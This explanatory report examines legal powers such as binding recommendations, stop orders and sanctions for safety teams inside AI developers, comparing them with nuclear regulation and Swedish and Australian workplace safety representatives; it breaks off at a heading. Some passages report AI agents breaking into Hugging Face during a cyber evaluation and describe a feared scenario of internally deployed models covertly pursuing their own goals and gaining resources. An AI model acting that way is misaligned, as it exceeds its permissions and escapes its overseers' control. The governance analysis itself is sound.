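# Legal powers for safety teams inside AI developers: binding recommendations, stop orders and sanctions

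## What a company safety team can and cannot compel

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, employ safety teams to find out how dangerous a new model is and to limit the danger. A safety team tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, checks the safeguards meant to prevent such uses, and reports the results to management. Several developers have a safety framework, a written policy on which dangers they test for and what they do when a model crosses a threshold. The safety team can advise against a release but usually cannot prevent it, even when its objection is well founded. Some employees in nuclear plants, banks and aircraft makers do have the power to prevent actions, not only to advise against them.

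Suppose a developer plans to release a model to people outside the company on Monday. On Friday afternoon, the safety team's lead learns that a tester has just talked the model into explaining how to culture a dangerous pathogen, which its safeguards should prevent. The lead sends the chief executive a memo recommending a three-week delay. The chief executive thinks the risk is small, has customers waiting, and decides to go ahead. Under the ordinary American rules, the lead can do little more inside the company than try to persuade the directors.

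### Why the lead can only advise

Many technology companies are Delaware corporations with staff in California. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* places a corporation's business and affairs under the management or direction of its board of directors, unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation (its charter) provides otherwise. The board has general power to make business decisions, and courts defer to directors who act loyally and carefully, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*. Whether to launch a product is one such decision. Incorporating in another state would change little, since every state has an equivalent provision, according to a law textbook on Open Casebook.

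The board delegates most decisions to officers, who delegate to staff. Under the Delaware Code, the bylaws or a board resolution set an officer's duties, and officers serve until a successor takes over or until they resign or are removed. The safety lead's authority is therefore delegated, and the board can withdraw it. If the board has resolved that no model may be released without the lead's consent, it can reverse that with a new resolution.

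The memo has some legal weight. The Code fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. Directors who approve the launch after reading the memo could not claim to have relied on it, and would have to defend the decision on other grounds. But the provision does not oblige them to follow a report's recommendations.

US employment law usually gives the lead little job security. California Labor Code's *Section 2922* (2024) lets either party end a job of no specified term at will. The California Department of Industrial Relations explains in *Termination of Employment* that neither side owes the other advance notice unless they agreed to it, though a union contract may set different terms. Every US state except Montana presumes employment to be at will, according to Justia's *At-Will Employment & Relevant Legal Implications*, whereas employers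 in most other countries need a cause to dismiss someone. A company can also usually change the terms of an at-will job without notice, so instead of dismissing the lead, the chief executive could move them to another post and ask the successor for a second opinion.

An employer may not dismiss even an at-will employee for an illegal reason, and courts in many states also protect employees against dismissals that violate public policy. The National Conference of State Legislatures describes this public-policy exception as the most widely recognised of three common-law exceptions, but warns that the at-will presumption is strong and that employees find it difficult to prove their case. Most states look for a policy in sources such as the state constitution, so the company's own safety framework would probably not count. A successful claim would compensate the dismissed lead months later, but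 it would not have delayed the release.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows the same default in a developer's own rules. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews the evidence on each model the framework covers. It can recommend release, ask for further tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or different conditions. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. Leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Leadership may also decide without the group's participation, since the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decisions, and the board may reverse them where necessary.

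There are good reasons to keep a safety team advisory. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies to AI companies a risk management model that banks and many other large firms use. Managers who build and sell the product are responsible for its risks. Risk and compliance staff support, monitor and challenge them, and internal auditors report independently to the board. This keeps responsibility with the people who run the business. A veto for the risk staff would blur that responsibility, and a well-known complaint about layered oversight is that nobody takes charge when several people share control. But risk staff often sit too close to the people who chase revenue and may see only what those people choose to show them, a weakness that bears directly on the Friday memo. Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the model reduces risk, so its use in other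 industries does not establish that advice is enough.

### The three powers

Three legal powers would change the lead's position. A binding recommendation is a safety finding that the company must act on unless a named person or body overrules it by a set procedure. A stop order is a legally binding instruction, from the lead or someone else, to halt or delay an activity such as training, releasing or operating a model. A sanction is a penalty for defying either: a fine, the loss of a licence, a ban from office or prosecution.

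Recommendations differ in how much they require of the chief executive. Plain advice requires nothing, not even a reply. An accept-or-explain duty requires the chief executive to follow the recommendation or state the reasons for refusing. This can matter a good deal, because a signed refusal names the person who took the risk and gives directors, regulators and courts a record to review afterwards, but the chief executive can still launch. A binding recommendation to delay a launch by three weeks takes effect unless the person with the power to overrule it does so in the prescribed way.

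OpenAI's framework falls between plain advice and an accept-or-explain rule. The company promises to publish its reasoning for decisions on major deployments, with redactions where necessary, and employees may ask for a summary of the group's recommendation. But the decision-making rules do not require leadership to answer each of the group's objections, or to answer any of them before launch.

These powers work poorly on their own. A stop order without a sanction depends on the goodwill of the person it restrains. A sanction without a stop order applies only after the violation, which is a serious defect if outsiders can download the model and keep it. A binding recommendation is only as strong as the procedure for lawfully overriding it, and it is little more than advice if the chief executive can overrule the safety lead with a one-line email.

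### Five questions to ask of any such power

- Where does the power come from? Management can usually rewrite a company policy. Changing a charter takes a formal amendment, and an agreement with a public authority gives an outsider a say, though whether a company can bind itself permanently is a separate difficulty. Only a legislature can repeal a statute.
- What triggers it? The trigger may be a fact, such as a failed test, or somebody's finding that the risk is too high. It may allow the lead to act or require the lead to act. A chief executive will find a measured failure harder to dispute than a judgement, but no list of tests will cover every danger.
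- Who may override it? The answer should identify the person, the deadline, the form of the decision and who learns of it.
- What protects the person who uses it? Dismissal is the obvious threat. Reassignment, a smaller budget or a lawsuit over a delay that turns out to have been unnecessary can deter just as well.
- What follows if the company defies it? A penalty may fall on the company, on the executive who gave the order, or on nobody.

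These questions show how much OpenAI's framework depends on the company's consent. The power comes from company policy, and leadership decides on proposed changes through the same process as any other recommendation. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its model Astra neared the critical threshold for cyber capability. The triggers are comparatively precise. A model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Leadership can override the advisory group, subject to the board. For protection, employees have an internal policy on raising concerns.

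OpenAI promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action" where it substantiates a breach of its framework. But a chief executive who rejects the advisory group's recommendation does not breach the framework, because it allows the chief executive to do so.

A company controls whether its safety team exists. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a dispute over a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained. A power given to "the head of preparedness" would be of little use if management could abolish the post.

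### Three routes to a binding decision

A law or charter could bar the company from releasing a model until its safety officer personally signs the approval. The officer could then block a release by declining to sign, without having to issue an order. This is the quickest route, and it gives the decision to the person who knows the test results best. It also puts all the pressure on one employee. Unless the rule protects the officer's tenure and restricts who may act as a substitute, the chief executive can appoint a more agreeable safety officer and have the signature within days.

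Under a different arrangement, the lead reports to a committee of the board, and the committee decides. The Delaware Code already allows a board to set up a committee of one or more directors and give it nearly all the board's powers over the company's business. Such a committee could order the chief executive to wait. It could do so over a weekend, because members may meet by telephone and decide by majority vote once they have a quorum, normally a majority of the committee. They can also act without a meeting if every member consents in writing. Only directors can sit on a committee that exercises the board's powers, so a committee of staff does not qualify, however senior they are.

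The chief executive cannot dismiss a director the way a company dismisses an employee, and the board can replace the chief executive. But Schuett points out that non-executive directors work part-time and depend heavily on what executives tell them. The committee route needs a rule that the memo must reach the directors unedited and before the launch. It also needs directors who are willing to act on the memo, and stockholders can generally vote those directors out.

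The lead's report may instead trigger an order from a regulator or court. The lead sends the evidence to a public authority, which checks it and orders the company to hold the release. Neither management nor the board can withdraw such an order, and the company can face a real penalty for defying it. The difficulty is acting quickly, since the authority needs someone who can read a technical report on a Saturday, and a court generally cannot act until a party brings a case. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The best known, a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had happened in July. The suit may lead to penalties or new duties, but it came four months after the break-in and could not have prevented it.

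### Harm before release

The Hugging Face break-in also shows that a power to block releases can miss harm that arises from testing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the agents had been taking part in a cyber evaluation. There was no launch at that point for a safety lead to block.

A model does much of its work before release. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only to its developer. By the Friday of the memo, the developer's engineers may have been using the model for weeks to write code or run experiments. Stix and colleagues argue that the most advanced systems will appear inside companies first, possibly with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the public version. Their main worry is that a company will use a model for AI research while it covertly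 pursues its own goals, and that it could gain access to computing resources and influence its successors. They concede that outsiders know little about internal use, so the scenario rests more on reasoning about incentives and capabilities than on observed cases. The break-in does support the broader point that a model can harm outsiders before release.

OpenAI has since moved some of its checks earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI had held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra,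 while the company worked to meet its own standards. These are substantial changes of practice, but the November post promises only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, covers models that it has deployed externally and "in some cases internally". The framework refers readers back to the appendix that gives the group only an advisory role for details of who decides on deployment.

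The wording of a stop order therefore matters as much as its force. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and concluded that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. A few definitions expressly include internal use. A safety lead with power over "release" could keep a model from customers but might not be able to stop colleagues from using it. Power over "deployment" might cover internal use too, but probably not a training run, because nobody has yet put the model to use.

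## Nuclear law gives staff inside the plant authority to stop work, 1954–2006

American nuclear rules apply from the design stage, so they largely avoid the gaps left by a stop order that covers only release. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants*, usually called Appendix B, covers designing, buying, building, testing, operating and repairing a plant's safety equipment. An inspector can object to a bad weld years before the reactor produces power.

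The operator's licence makes these rules binding. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 bars companies from running a civilian reactor without one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that has issued these licences since 1975, attaches conditions to each of them. For example, Constellation Energy may run a reactor at Nine Mile Point in Oswego County, New York, only under the procedures and limitations in its NRC licence.

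The conditions make internal safety work a legal duty of the company. Operators must maintain a quality-assurance programme and control changes to it, according to the NRC's *Regulations, Standard Review Plan, SECY Paper, and NUREG-1055 Regarding Quality Assurance*. They also need the NRC's approval before weakening the programme's commitments. If a manager takes away authority that the programme gives an inspector, the company is in breach even if the weld the inspector complained about turns out to be sound.

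### Staff who can hold up the work

The first criterion of Appendix B, which dates from 1970, covers the people who check that safety equipment will work in service. They must have enough authority and organisational freedom to identify problems, to start, recommend or provide solutions, and to verify that colleagues have carried them out. They must report to a level of management that can give them this freedom, including "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". Whoever is responsible for the programme at a site must have direct access to the managers they need.

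Appendix B does not define "sufficient", although much depends on the word. Operators may also choose their own organisational structure. The first criterion does not expressly include a power to stop work, although some operators write one into their quality-assurance programmes.

A later criterion deals with hold points, which are stages in a job beyond which work may not proceed until the operator's designated representative consents. An inspector can stop the job by withholding consent, without issuing an order. The inspector must not be the person who did the work. Appendix B does not prescribe where the hold points go, and the operator has to identify them in its documents beforehand. They therefore suit foreseeable risks, such as a weld that concrete will soon cover, better than unexpected ones.

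The NRC's *Authority and responsibilities for the radiation protection program* requires hospitals that use radioactive materials to give one named employee a more explicit power to stop work. Management appoints a radiation safety officer, who agrees in writing to run the hospital's radiation protection programme. The hospital must set out the officer's authority in writing and provide enough authority, time and resources for the officer to identify problems, start or recommend corrections, "stop unsafe operations", and verify that the corrections happen.

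The rule contains no procedure for management to override the officer. A hospital director who orders staff to carry on after the officer has stopped an unsafe treatment risks breaching the duty to give the officer that authority. A hospital also generally needs a licence amendment before it changes its radiation safety officer, which makes it hard for the director to bring in someone more agreeable. It may use a temporary officer for up to 60 days a year, but the substitute must have the required qualifications and the hospital must notify the NRC. The officer may delegate tasks to associates, but not the authority.

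These provisions give the signature route the protection against quick replacement that it needs, but they still leave the officer to judge what counts as unsafe. *Radiation Safety Officer for industrial radiography*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers the use of radiation to look for flaws in metal and includes stopping operations "when necessary" in the officer's role. A radiography officer who sees a danger and does nothing cannot easily argue that the decision belonged to someone else.

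### Limits that require a shutdown

Reactor operators must shut down the reactor when certain measurements fall outside set limits, so they do not always have to decide whether a risk is acceptable. *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5* (Lochbaum, 2013) explains that these limits appear in the plant's technical specifications, which form Appendix A to the operating licence. The limits are derived from the plant's safety analysis. In an example from the NRC, the analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, and the limit is set at the same figure.

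The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications* sets different consequences for exceeding different kinds of limit. Safety limits protect the physical barriers that keep radioactivity inside the plant. Any automatic protective device specified for a safety limit must act before the reactor exceeds that limit. If the reactor still exceeds it, the operator must shut the reactor down, notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and investigate the cause. The operator may not restart the reactor until the NRC authorises it.

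The specifications also set limiting conditions for operation, which are the minimum equipment and performance needed to run the plant safely. When the plant does not meet one, the operator must shut down or take a remedial action that the specifications permit. Many of these conditions require backup equipment to be in working order. The NRC explained in 1980 that when a plant loses a backup, the operator has a fixed period before it must put the plant in a safe condition.

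Suppose a plant has two emergency cooling pumps, and its specifications allow 72 hours to repair one of them. If one fails at 9 a.m. on Monday, the reactor can keep running during repairs, but the operator must start shutting it down if the pump is still broken at 9 a.m. on Thursday. Now suppose both pumps fail at 9 a.m. on Monday, and the specifications allow no time to repair them. One plant's specifications, held by the NRC, contain a default rule for such cases. The operator must go immediately to hot shutdown, in which the chain reaction has stopped but the coolant remains hot, and then to cold shutdown within the next 36 hours. Counting from the failure, the deadline would be 9 p.m. on Tuesday. The operator can end the countdown by returning the plant to a permitted condition.

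In an emergency, staff on shift may depart from the licence if they must act immediately to protect the public and no action it permits would be adequate. They need approval from at least a senior operator who personally holds an NRC licence. Protecting the public is the only permitted reason for this narrow override, so staff cannot use it in response to electricity prices.

An automatic limit can be set only after someone has worked out which readings are dangerous. Nuclear engineers can calculate how much pressure a steel vessel will withstand. An AI developer would need a comparable basis for linking a test score to a real danger.

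### Protection for the person who objects

Congress added a ban on retaliation to nuclear law in 1978, according to an information notice from the NRC. The NRC's rule, *Employee protection* (2011) in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers dismissal and any other action that affects an employee's pay or conditions. It protects employees who report a possible violation to their employer or the NRC, or who refuse to take part in an unlawful practice after telling their employer why it is illegal. Employers also may not use settlement or employment agreements to stop staff from reporting concerns.

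An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order reinstatement, back pay and compensation. Separately, the NRC can fine the employer or suspend or revoke its licence, and it sometimes acts against the manager responsible, according to the NRC's *Sanctions for Discrimination Against Employees Who Raise Safety Concerns*. These protections are much stronger than those of an ordinary at-will employee.

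Employers may still discipline protected staff for legitimate reasons, so a case often depends on why a manager acted. The protection generally covers activities related to enforcing nuclear requirements, so an engineer who stops a job on a hunch and can't identify a possible violation may have a weaker claim than one who reports a missed inspection. In 2003 the NRC's commissioners also rejected a staff proposal to make rules on whether plants maintain a climate in which people feel free to speak up, and asked for guidance on best practice instead.

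The agency does pursue large employers. In August 2020 it proposed a fine of $606,942 against the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility that runs three nuclear plants, after finding that managers had retaliated against two employees who raised concerns. The utility disputed the findings. Even a successful case addresses retaliation only after it has happened, and a reactor may have kept running in the meantime.

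### What the regulator can add

The NRC can order a licensee to change or stop its activities, and can suspend or revoke its licence. The company can normally seek a hearing before an order takes effect, but the agency can make the order effective immediately if public health or safety requires it or if the violation was wilful. The company may still demand a hearing and ask the presiding officer to lift the immediate effect, on the ground that the order rests on suspicion, unfounded allegations or error. Unless the officer agrees, a plant ordered to shut down must stay shut during the proceedings.

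The NRC used this power in March 1987 against Philadelphia Electric, after learning that control-room staff at its Peach Bottom plant had been sleeping on duty. The agency treated the staff's conduct as sufficient reason, although no pipe had burst and no instrument had recorded a dangerous reading. The plant did not restart for about two years.

Fines are a less drastic sanction. The maximum is now above $300,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation can count as a separate one. The NRC took 71 "escalated" enforcement actions against companies and individuals in 2025, compared with 73 in 2024, according to Morgan Lewis, a law firm with nuclear clients. These actions include more than fines and cover all NRC licensees, most of which are not power plants.

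Resident inspectors are NRC employees who work at a plant full-time. The agency introduced them in the late 1970s and later placed them at every operating plant. They can enter the control room unannounced, attend meetings and read maintenance reports. They are the nearest nuclear counterpart to the embedded evaluators whom some AI developers have agreed to admit. They normally report problems to an NRC regional office, which decides what to do, so the value of their access depends on whether they recognise a problem and how their superiors respond.

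### Davis-Besse, 2001–2006

The Davis-Besse plant near Toledo, Ohio, had all these safeguards when corrosion nearly penetrated its reactor vessel. In early 2001, engineers at another plant found cracks in the nozzles that carry control rods through the vessel lid. If a crack ran right round a nozzle, the pressure inside the vessel could eject the nozzle, and coolant would escape through the hole. In August 2001 the NRC asked operators of similar reactors for information and wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year.

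FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until a refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002. NRC staff thought the plant might well have cracked nozzles and drafted an order requiring it to shut down by 31 December, but they never issued the order. After meetings with the company, the agency accepted a compromise date of 16 February 2002.

Workers repairing the nozzles that March found a football-sized cavity in the vessel's lid. Boric acid in the leaking coolant had eaten through more than six inches of carbon steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the coolant there, and it was not designed to bear the pressure alone.

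The NRC's inspector general, who investigates the agency from within, reported in December 2002 that a wish to reduce the financial impact on FirstEnergy had largely driven the decision. The report also criticised the agency for informally expecting near-absolute proof of a safety problem before it would shut a plant, when the law required much less. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, disputed the findings and defended his staff's decision.

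The compromise delayed the shutdown by less than seven weeks, and no accident happened in that time. But the NRC did not know about the cavity when it agreed to wait, so the good outcome does not show that its judgement was sound. The case is a warning about how those with the power to stop work weigh uncertainty. Appendix B protects a plant's inspectors from pressure over cost and schedule, but according to the inspector general, the cost of a shutdown had influenced the NRC.

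The earlier failure inside the plant lasted far longer. The acid had been corroding the lid for years, and staff had left deposits there after successive refuelling shutdowns. Rust particles clogged air monitor filters so often that workers changed them every couple of days. The technical specifications prohibited any leakage through the vessel itself, so the leak should have forced a shutdown within hours. But they also allowed up to one gallon a minute of leakage from unidentified sources, and the measured rate stayed well below that. Because staff did not identify the source of the coolant, the stricter rule did not lead to a shutdown.

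The plant's quality-assurance staff had the legal authority to raise the problem. FirstEnergy's own reviews in 2002 found that they had failed to do so effectively and that management had put production first. NRC inspectors at the site also failed to recognise how serious the signs were. Staff will not use a power to stop work if they accept the same reassuring explanation as everyone else.

In April 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, the largest in its history, and FirstEnergy paid it. Most of the fine was for restarting the reactor in 2000 without finding and fixing the leak. In January 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution and admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC while arguing for the later inspection date. Juries later convicted two former employees of misleading the agency and acquitted a contractor.

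The NRC did not allow a restart until March 2004, and the longer shutdown cost FirstEnergy roughly $600 million in repairs and replacement electricity. The record fine was less than 1 per cent of that sum. A company deciding whether to defy a stop order would probably worry more about losing permission to operate than about the fine, which is one reason nuclear regulators have more leverage than an agency that can only impose penalties.

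### Advisers who must receive an answer

Some nuclear safety bodies cannot stop work but can demand a reasoned reply. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to oversee the factories and laboratories where the Department of Energy makes and maintains nuclear weapons. The NRC does not license most of these sites, and the department largely regulates itself. The board has up to five members, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent.

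When the board makes a formal recommendation, the Energy Secretary generally has 45 days to accept or reject it, in whole or in part, and must publish the answer. A Secretary who accepts it must produce a plan to carry it out. After a rejection, the board can reaffirm or revise its recommendation, and the Secretary must make a final decision and explain it to Congress. If the board finds an imminent or severe threat, its recommendation also goes to the president, who decides whether to accept it.

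Energy Secretaries have accepted almost all of the board's recommendations, though some only in part. This is a good record for a body that cannot issue fines or shut down facilities. The acceptance rate may overstate the board's influence, because members can avoid a public defeat by recommending what the department is likely to accept. The department has also missed its own deadlines for carrying out recommendations it accepted, falling years behind on one from 1994 to make leftover plutonium and other dangerous materials safe.

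An adviser also needs access to information and staff. In 2018 the department issued an order restricting the board's access to both. The board objected, and Congress strengthened the board's right of access in 2019.

A standard condition of British nuclear site licences requires the operator to set up a nuclear safety committee, with some members from outside its own operations, and to consult the committee on specified safety matters. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the national regulator, must approve the committee's terms of reference. The operator may reject the committee's advice, but it must notify ONR as soon as practicable and give its reasons.

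An Energy Secretary who rejects a recommendation has to answer to Congress and the public, while a British operator has to answer to a regulator that can direct it to shut down a plant or process and refuse consent for a restart. The committee's advice is not binding, but rejecting it for a poor reason can lead the regulator to issue a binding order. Another licence condition requires operators to control organisational changes that could affect safety, so a British operator could not simply disband its safety department and tell the regulator afterwards.

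Congress established the NRC's expert advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, by statute in 1957. The committee can recommend that the agency start making a new rule and receive a response within 90 days. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), a rule that the NRC published in November 2026 would end this process and limit the committee to reviews that the agency believes the statute requires. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by 17 December. The NRC could still ask the committee for a particular study, but the committee would have less power to press the agency on a subject it preferred to leave alone.

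### Fewer inspections from 2026

The NRC is also reducing its own inspections. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency, through Executive Order 14300, to cut unnecessary burdens on operators. In March 2026 the NRC (2026) approved changes that it expects to reduce routine inspection hours by 38 per cent. Each operating plant will keep at least two resident inspectors.

One cut reduces the inspections that check whether a plant finds and fixes its own problems, the work that matters most after Davis-Besse. A team of two inspectors will now do this review every three years, instead of a team of four every two years. NRC staff had observed that this procedure produced more findings than any other, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The staff had proposed folding the review into smaller annual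 checks, but the commissioners kept a separate team because of the review's importance.

There is a reasonable case for lighter inspection. American plants have a strong recent safety record. The five resident-inspector procedures that the NRC eliminated had uncovered few problems, and the agency moved their most important requirements into other procedures. Some problems that operators themselves find will also no longer count towards closer oversight, which gives plants a reason to look for them. But a good record under the old inspections does not establish how plants will perform under fewer. The agency is also losing experienced people. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that interns and fellows would replace some of its most senior staff, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

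The legal position of the plants' own safety staff has changed less so far. A March 2026 amendment to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Employee protection* extended the ban on retaliation to a new set of licensing rules for advanced reactors. But in July 2026 the NRC proposed Appendix T, an optional alternative to Appendix B that would match quality checks to how much each part of a plant matters to safety. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reported that the agency hoped to put a final rule before the commissioners around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. If an operator chose Appendix T, its inspectors' independence from cost and schedule would depend on that appendix's wording.

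## Elected workplace safety representatives gain power to issue notices and stop work, 1974–2011

Nuclear inspectors' authority to stop work depends largely on programmes that their employers write and a regulator oversees. In Sweden and Australia, statute gives a similar power directly to safety representatives, who are ordinary employees chosen by their colleagues or their union. Management cannot replace them with someone more compliant. The power applies in warehouses and hospitals as well as in dangerous industries.

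Swedish workers won the legal right to choose safety representatives in 1912, before workers anywhere else, according to the Lund University sociologist Kjellberg (2019). The representatives gained the right to halt dangerous work in 1974, during a period of union and political radicalism. In Australia, federal law let safety representatives issue notices by 1991, and a model law of 2011 set out the present system.

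### The Swedish safety stop

The Government of Sweden's *Work Environment Act* (1977) lets a representative stop work that involves "immediate and serious danger to the life or health of an employee". The representative must first ask the employer to remove the danger. If the employer does not do so immediately, the representative may order the work to stop until the Swedish Work Environment Authority, the state inspectorate, makes a decision.

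The Swedish Work Environment Authority's *Suspension of work by safety representatives* describes the procedure. The representative tells the employer, orally or in writing, that the work is suspended and why, and keeps a written record. If the employer agrees that the danger exists and fixes it, work resumes once the representative is satisfied, and nobody has to contact the authority.

An employer who disagrees must call the authority to have the stop lifted. An inspector normally visits the same day or the next, though the authority sometimes decides by telephone. The authority either prohibits the work or allows it to resume at once. Both sides can appeal to an administrative court within three weeks.

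Work stays halted under this procedure during the dispute, and the employer has to seek the override. The representative does not need to prove the danger beforehand. Arbetet's *Larm om asbest på hotell Sheraton* (2026) reports that a representative stopped electrical work at a Stockholm hotel over asbestos in March 2026. According to the complaint to the authority, electricians had scraped sprayed asbestos insulation while pulling conduits across it. The client replied that nobody had tested the material but that a clean-up would begin by Monday. The electrical firm's staff did not accept this.

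A representative may also suspend work that someone is doing alone if safety requires it, and may enforce the authority's bans. When inspectors barred a restaurant from using an unguarded slicer and mixer, they wrote in their decision that the safety representative could stop the work if the owner ignored the ban, according to Dagens Vimmerby's *Myndighet förelägger restaurang i kommunen med omedelbara förbud*. The inspectorate therefore has someone on site who can enforce a ban after its inspector has left.

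Representatives are not liable for losses that a stop causes, and the Act does not expressly require them to have acted in good faith. An employer may not obstruct representatives or give them worse conditions because of their role, and one who does so owes damages, including for non-financial harm. After leaving the role, a representative must have the same conditions as if they had never held it.

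Someone still has to enforce these rights. *Skyddsombudets uppdrag sågs som administrativ börda* (2026), from the scientists' union Naturvetarna, covers representatives who received damages after their employer hindered their work. One described more than five years of late consultation and missing documents. The employer cited secrecy and administrative burden, arguments that an AI developer might well make to its safety staff. Swedish law gives representatives access to the documents they need and bars them from improperly disclosing trade secrets.

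### When an employer ignores the stop

Anyone who intentionally or negligently defies the authority's order or ban can face a fine or up to a year in prison, unless the authority has attached a conditional financial penalty to it. The text of this offence does not include stops ordered by a representative. An employer who continues the work despite such a stop may be obstructing the representative and so owe damages, a weaker threat than prosecution.

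Arbetet's *Företaget struntade i skyddsombudet Daniels stopp* (2026) describes an example of this difficulty in the town of Bollebygd. Daniel Lundblad, a regional representative for the electricians' union, saw installers fitting solar panels on a preschool roof without harnesses or guard rails. The roof was 5.5 metres high, and work above two metres requires fall protection. Lundblad waved the installers down, then phoned their manager to say he was ordering a stop. The installers stopped work.

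A few days later he found the same company's workers on a school roof with incomplete rails, and stopped that job too. The manager sent photographs of proper rails the next day, so Lundblad lifted the second stop. The first was still in force a couple of weeks later, when he saw people working on the preschool again. The union reported the company to the police. That day the company sent Lundblad the training certificates and risk assessments he had requested, and he replied that the stop still applied. By the following day the installers had finished and left.

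The company had never asked the authority to lift the stop, according to the union. The police report came after the installers had already been put at risk. Lundblad had ordered many stops since 2006 and said this was the first time an employer had kept working despite one. His experience suggests that most employers comply without resistance, but it is one representative's account in a newspaper owned by a trade union confederation.

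### Requests about slower harms

When a hazard is serious but not immediate, a Swedish representative can formally ask the employer for safety measures or an investigation. The employer must confirm receipt immediately and reply without delay. If it fails to do so, or does not deal with the request within a reasonable time, the representative can take the matter to the authority, which must consider issuing an order.

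The result then depends on how the authority interprets its role. In December 2025, representatives at a warehouse of the grocery company Ica complained of stress, real-time monitoring and targets that left workers too little time to use the toilet. Arbetet's *Facket besvikna på Arbetsmiljöverket efter lagrets larm* (2026) reported that inspectors held one meeting in a warehouse office and another by video, then closed the case without speaking to workers on the warehouse floor.

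The inspector found the representatives credible when they said staff felt stressed and hounded. But Ica had a system for investigating and correcting risks, as the law required, and the monitoring itself fell outside the authority's remit. A regional representative complained that the authority had relied entirely on Ica's word. The authority can examine only what representatives have asked the employer to do, so a badly drafted request can also limit the inquiry. A regulator that checked whether an AI developer had a risk process, without testing the model, could reach a similar result.

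### Australian notices that become binding

Australian governments enact a shared model law, sometimes with changes. Its current text is Safe Work Australia's *Model WHS Bill* (2025). The federal version is the Australian Government's *Work Health and Safety Act 2011* (2011). WorkSafe WA's *Provisional improvement notice* explains that Western Australia's 2020 Act gives representatives the same two powers.

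Workers in a defined group elect one of their members as representative for three years. A majority of the group can remove the representative, but the employer cannot. The employer must provide paid time for the role and, on request, pay for an approved training course that the representative chooses. A representative who has not completed the initial training, or an equivalent, cannot use either power.

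A provisional improvement notice orders someone to correct a breach of safety law. To issue one, a representative must reasonably believe that the person is breaking the law, or has broken it in circumstances that make a repeat likely. The representative consults the person before issuing the notice. SafeWork SA's *Provisional improvement notices* says that representatives in South Australia should explain what needs fixing, listen to the other side's views and allow enough time to fix it.

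The written notice must identify the legal provision, briefly explain the breach and set a deadline at least eight days away. It may recommend a remedy, but ignoring that recommendation is not an offence. The employer must correct the breach but can choose how. The corresponding section of Safe Work Australia's *Model WHS Act* (2011) had provided for "directions" on the remedy.

The recipient has seven days to ask the regulator for a review, and the deadline for correcting the breach must be at least eight days after the notice is issued. An employer who neither seeks a review nor complies commits an offence and faces a fine. The notice closely matches a binding recommendation, because the representative's finding takes effect unless someone outside management sets it aside.

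A request for review suspends the notice until an inspector decides. The inspector must visit as soon as practicable and can confirm, change or cancel the notice. The *Regulatory guide* from Comcare, the federal workplace safety regulator, explains that inspectors consider the circumstances afresh rather than only checking whether the representative's belief was reasonable. A confirmed notice becomes the inspector's own improvement notice, which the employer can challenge through further internal and external review.

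Notices are therefore suited to hazards that don't need immediate action. For urgent hazards, a representative can direct workers in the group to stop work if the representative has a reasonable concern that the work would expose them to a serious risk from an immediate or imminent hazard. The representative must first consult the employer and try to resolve the issue. If the danger is too pressing for that, the representative must consult the employer as soon as practicable after giving the direction. Either side can ask an inspector to help settle the matter.

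The direction goes to the workers, whereas a Swedish stop suspends the task itself. An Australian worker can also refuse dangerous work without any direction. Both routes rely on the work needing people, which is a drawback when applying the idea to software. Telling engineers to leave their desks would not halt a training run already under way.

Australian representatives are not personally liable for what they do in good faith under the Act. The law also makes retaliation easier to prove than in many employment disputes. Once prosecutors have proved the harmful treatment and the worker's protected role, and produced evidence linking the two, the court presumes that the role was the dominant reason for the treatment unless the employer proves otherwise. Courts can order compensation or reinstatement, and a worker can bring a civil claim without waiting for a prosecution.

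### How often representatives use these powers

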